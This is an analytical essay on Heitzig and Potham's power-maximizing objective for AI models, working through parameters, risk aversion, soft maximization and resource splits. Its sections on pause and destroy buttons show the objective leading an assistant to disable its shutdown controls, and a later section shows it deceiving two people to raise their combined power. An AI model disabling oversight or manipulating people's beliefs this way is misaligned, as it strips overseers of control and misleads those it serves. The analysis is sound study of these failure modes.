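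The parameter η is positive and controls how strongly the assistant prefers an even level of power over time. Suppose that in a staggered schedule, Ana has 1 bit of power today and 2 tomorrow, while Ben has 2 today and 1 tomorrow. In a matched schedule, both have 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow. With ξ = 1 and no discounting, the two schedules score the same when η = 1. When η = 2, the assistant prefers the staggered schedule because its total is lower, at 1.125 compared with 1.25. When η = 0.5, it prefers the matched schedule. Heitzig and Potham used a similar pair of schedules in their 2025 version to explain why they wanted η to be greater than 1. The 2026 version allows any positive η, so it no longer guarantees a preference for the staggered schedule.

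They derive T from axioms much like those for P and again choose the exponential that levels off, because they want the assistant to even out power over time. As with P, the alternatives are already ruled out by a disempowerment-focus axiom, which here applies to moments in time.

### Adding up chances

If the assistant can't tell which course of events will follow, it computes

L = −log₂ E[(total charge)^ρ],

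where E is the expected value over the possible futures and ρ is a positive number that sets its aversion to risk. Suppose one action leads to a total charge of 2.5 for certain, and another leads to 1 or 4 with equal probability. When ρ = 1, the two are equally good, because the gamble also averages 2.5. When ρ = 2, the assistant compares 6.25 with 8.5 and plays safe. When ρ = 0.5, it gambles. In bits, the gamble has the higher average T, at −1 compared with −1.32, so even an assistant with ρ = 1 is averse to risk if we measure outcomes in bits.

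Only ρ = 1 allows the assistant to compute L one step at a time:

2^(−L(s)) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γᵣ E[2^(−L(s′))].

The long-term charge of a state s is its present charge plus the discounted expected long-term charge of the next state, s′. This is a Bellman equation, the kind that most reinforcement learning algorithms solve. It holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which isn't true once the sum is raised to a power.

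With any ρ other than 1, the best action can depend on the past. Suppose ρ = 2, there is no discounting, and the safe action adds a charge of 2.6 instead of 2.5. If there has been no charge so far, the safe action scores 6.76 and the gamble averages 8.5, so the safe action is better. If the accumulated charge is already 10, the safe action scores 12.6² ≈ 158.8 and the gamble averages 158.5, so the gamble is better. To follow its original plan, an assistant would have to keep track of how badly off people had been. When ρ = 1, past charges add the same amount to both options, so they don't affect the choice.

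### Why the assistant doesn't fully maximize

The assistant doesn't always take the action with the highest score. If Q is an action's score in bits, calculated from the long-term power of the states it may lead to, the assistant chooses the action with a probability proportional to

2^(βᵣQ).

This is soft maximization. A larger βᵣ makes the assistant more likely to choose the best action, and with an infinite βᵣ the assistant always chooses it. If βᵣ = 5, the assistant is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores 1 bit lower.

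Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for a finite βᵣ. The world model may be wrong, and their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, so full maximization could drive those aspects to undesirable extremes. The 2025 version adds that some exploration helps the assistant improve its model.

However, soft maximization helps mostly when the scores are close. If an error makes a harmful action look 3 bits better than a harmless one, an assistant with βᵣ = 5 still chooses the harmful action about 33,000 times as often. It can also lead to bad choices even when the measure is right. With one good action and a thousand others each 1 bit worse, the assistant chooses the good one only 3% of the time.

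The 2025 version illustrates this drawback with a robot that opens boxes of switches. The robot hands the person the switches with labels that people can read, but it must flip the rest itself to reach the next box. If some switches would destroy the world, a softly maximizing robot will sometimes flip one. As later boxes contain more of these switches, the expected loss eventually outweighs the benefit of opening another box. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it would make many mistakes, using a small βᵣ, and then act with a larger one.

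Softness also makes the assistant less careful about distant harm. Heitzig and Potham say their policy discourages disempowerment in the far future too, because a delay lowers every action's score by the same number of bits. Their argument holds for a common delay in reaching people's goals, but not for harm that follows a period of normal life. Suppose aggregate power is 2 bits, η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, and an action would permanently reduce power to 0. With βᵣ = 5, the assistant is 1,024 times as likely to choose a harmless alternative if the loss starts immediately, 4.7 times if it starts 20 steps later, and only 1.08 times if it starts 50 steps later.

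### People first or lifetimes first

L combines people at each moment and then combines the moments. The lifetime version of the objective reverses this order:

Lₕ = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵏ 2^(−ηIₕ))^ρ], L′ = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξLₕ).

Here Iₕ is person h's power at a given moment, k counts the steps from now, and the last sum runs over people. The discount factor γ can differ between people, and life expectancy could inform it. With η = ξ = 1, an assistant that used 0.9 for a young person and 0.8 for an old one would give a permanent improvement for the old person half as much weight as the same improvement for the young one.

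The order matters at the corridor gate. Ana and Ben have 1 bit each while the gate is shut, and opening it gives one of them 3 bits and the other 0. The table shows the total charge under each arrangement, with ρ = 1 and equal weight on every moment. A lower charge is better, and only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Order and parameters | Gate shut | Taking turns | Always open for Ana |
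|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People first, ξ = 1, η = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Lifetimes first, ξ = 1, η = 1 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Lifetimes first, ξ = 1, η = 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Lifetimes first, ξ = 2, η = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

If the assistant combines people first and ξ = 1, it keeps the gate shut whatever η is, because opening the gate makes P worse at that moment and nothing at another moment can make up for it. Combining people first also gives taking turns the same score as always leaving the gate open for Ana, because P doesn't depend on which person has which amount of power.

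If the assistant combines lifetimes first, it allows turns when η is low enough, but with ξ = 1 it has no reason to prefer them to serving Ana permanently. The formula then adds up everyone's charges over all moments, so it makes no difference whether they all fall on one person. A larger ξ penalizes a high lifetime charge more than proportionally. With ξ = 2 and η = 0.5, taking turns is best and serving Ana permanently is worst. A designer who wants people to share the gate therefore needs both the lifetime order and a ξ above 1.

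Heitzig and Potham also combine people first because this gives the assistant a reward at each step, −2^(−ηP), which suits reinforcement learning. They add that economists who study growth and climate policy usually do the same, while the lifetime order is more popular among philosophers of welfare. None of these reasons shows that it is fair to ignore whether the same person is always the one waiting.

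### Algorithms and a simulation

The 2025 version explains how to compute the objective. In a small world where no state repeats, the assistant can work backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases. The assistant first learns how each person would act given each possible goal. It then keeps this model fixed while it learns people's chances of attaining their goals together with its own policy. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because people's power depends on the assistant's policy, which is still changing.

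They tested a simple version in a gridworld with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and a goal square. The robot had no information about which square was the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and βᵣ = 5, with discount factors of 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way.

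This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without rewarding any of them individually. Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with another objective, and a person behind a locked door is an easy case for any measure of options.

The 2026 version announces a companion paper on estimating the measures in larger worlds and testing the approach. That paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet, so the predictions below about several people remain untested.

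### Dividing resources

Suppose the assistant can divide M units of some resource between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits of power. It then looks for the split with the lowest total charge,

2^(−ξf(m)) + 2^(−ξf(M − m)).

The supplement to the 2025 version contains a proof that an equal split is best if f is a straight line or flattens out, that is, if each extra unit adds no more power than the one before. A straight line is plausible for money if each unit pays someone to make one more independent choice in the buyer's favour. Heitzig and Potham also consider a world of yes-or-no features, each settled by a coin toss unless someone uses one unit to decide it. Here f is more complicated, but they state that an equal split is still best when the number of units is even.

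The result can change if small amounts of the resource are almost useless. Suppose power is the square of the resource and ξ = 1. With one unit to divide, an equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, for a total charge of 1.68. Giving the whole unit to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other none, for a total of 1.5, so the assistant concentrates the resource. With four units, an equal split gives each person 4 bits, for a total of 0.125, while concentration leaves the total above 1, so the assistant divides the units equally.

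The switch comes at about 1.9 units. The assistant would split a single unit equally only if ξ were above about 3.5. The formula therefore allows strong inequality when resources are scarce, even though it penalizes inequality in power. This is sometimes sensible, because some resources, such as a boat, are useless when divided. But the formula doesn't determine who gets the unit or compensate the person who goes without.

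Adding a small term that heavily penalises having nothing makes the best split give something to both people. When f(m) = m² + 0.1 log m, the best split of one unit gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

### Following social norms

Heitzig and Potham conjecture that the assistant will tend to follow norms that help people attain their goals, such as driving on the right. If most people expect others to drive on the right, they will do so themselves, and an assistant that drove on the left would cause collisions and reduce people's power. The assistant therefore drives on the right, although nobody programmed the rule as a goal.

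When the assistant meets a single driver who has no habit, both sides are equally good, but the assistant still benefits from committing to one so that the driver can adapt. If the driver is used to the right, the assistant commits to the right.

This argument works well for norms that solve a coordination problem. It is weaker for norms that benefit most people but disadvantage a few, such as a custom of serving some people last. Breaking such a norm might confuse the majority but help the minority, and the assistant's choice would depend on the size of these effects and on ξ.

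### Withholding the means of harm

The 2025 version considers a case of self-harm in which the assistant can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For a person with an option count of 100, with ξ = η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.99, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million. The extra option lowers the person's charge by at most 0.0001 per step, while a coma would raise it by nearly 1 in every later step.

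The 2026 version conjectures that the assistant would be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality between people. The formula doesn't clearly support this. If Ana and Ben have 100 options each, P falls by the same amount whether Ana puts herself or Ben in a coma. The conjecture is more convincing for a weapon that could be used on many people, since each victim would add nearly 1 to the total penalty.

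### Being paused or destroyed

Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives its user more choice, but pressing it takes away the assistant's help, temporarily for pause and permanently for destroy. In the 2026 version they prove, partly by approximation, that an assistant with one user will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. It disables both if the user would press them too often or depends heavily on its help.

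In the numerical example, the user's power is 100 with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and γᵣ = 0.99. The assistant leaves the pause button working if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11. These power levels are in bits in the proposition but are option counts in the proof's formulas.

Calculating in bits, with ξ = η = 1, leads to the same general conclusion. If the assistant's help is worth 1 bit, it never has a reason to disable the pause button. Assuming that pauses are rare, it leaves the destroy button working only if the user has less than about a 1 in 600 chance of pressing it per step. If its help is worth 3 bits, it disables the pause button if the user would keep it paused more than about a seventh of the time.

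The proof doesn't cover several people, but the same formula suggests that an assistant becomes harder to pause as more people rely on it. Suppose 20 people have equal power and only Ana has the pause button. The button gives her one extra bit, but each of the 20 people would lose 1 bit during a pause. The assistant disables the button if Ana would keep the assistant paused for more than about one thirty-ninth of the time. With a million people, the limit is about one two-millionth of the time.

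These calculations assume that the assistant is right about how much it helps. People are most likely to want a pause when they think it is wrong about that, and an assistant that overestimates its own usefulness has a stronger reason to disable the button. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that it may break down at any step. It would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it, and they would lose less from a pause.

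### Shaping what people believe about each other

An assistant that knows how people will behave could increase their power by telling them the truth, as when it tells Ana that the car is free. In an example from the 2025 version, a lie works better. Two fully rational people, each with a single goal, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their chances of attaining their goals.

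| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If each person correctly predicts the other's choice, one defects and the other cooperates. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their total charge is 1 + 9 = 10. If the assistant convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, because each expects a 1/3 chance of attaining their goal by cooperating and only 1/6 by defecting. Each then has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal, and the total charge falls to about 3.6. An assistant that maximizes aggregate power therefore deceives both people.

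Heitzig and Potham expect similar behaviour in other situations where correct beliefs lead people to poor results, but this is a conjecture. The example covers only one encounter. If these two people met every day, each would soon notice that the other cooperates and would start to defect, so the assistant would need new lies to maintain the result. The calculation also does not account for people discovering the lies and no longer trusting the assistant.

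Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases aggregate power. They nevertheless suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts. In this example the penalty would have to outweigh the fall in the total charge from 10 to 3.6, and even then one of the two people would have only a 1/3 chance.
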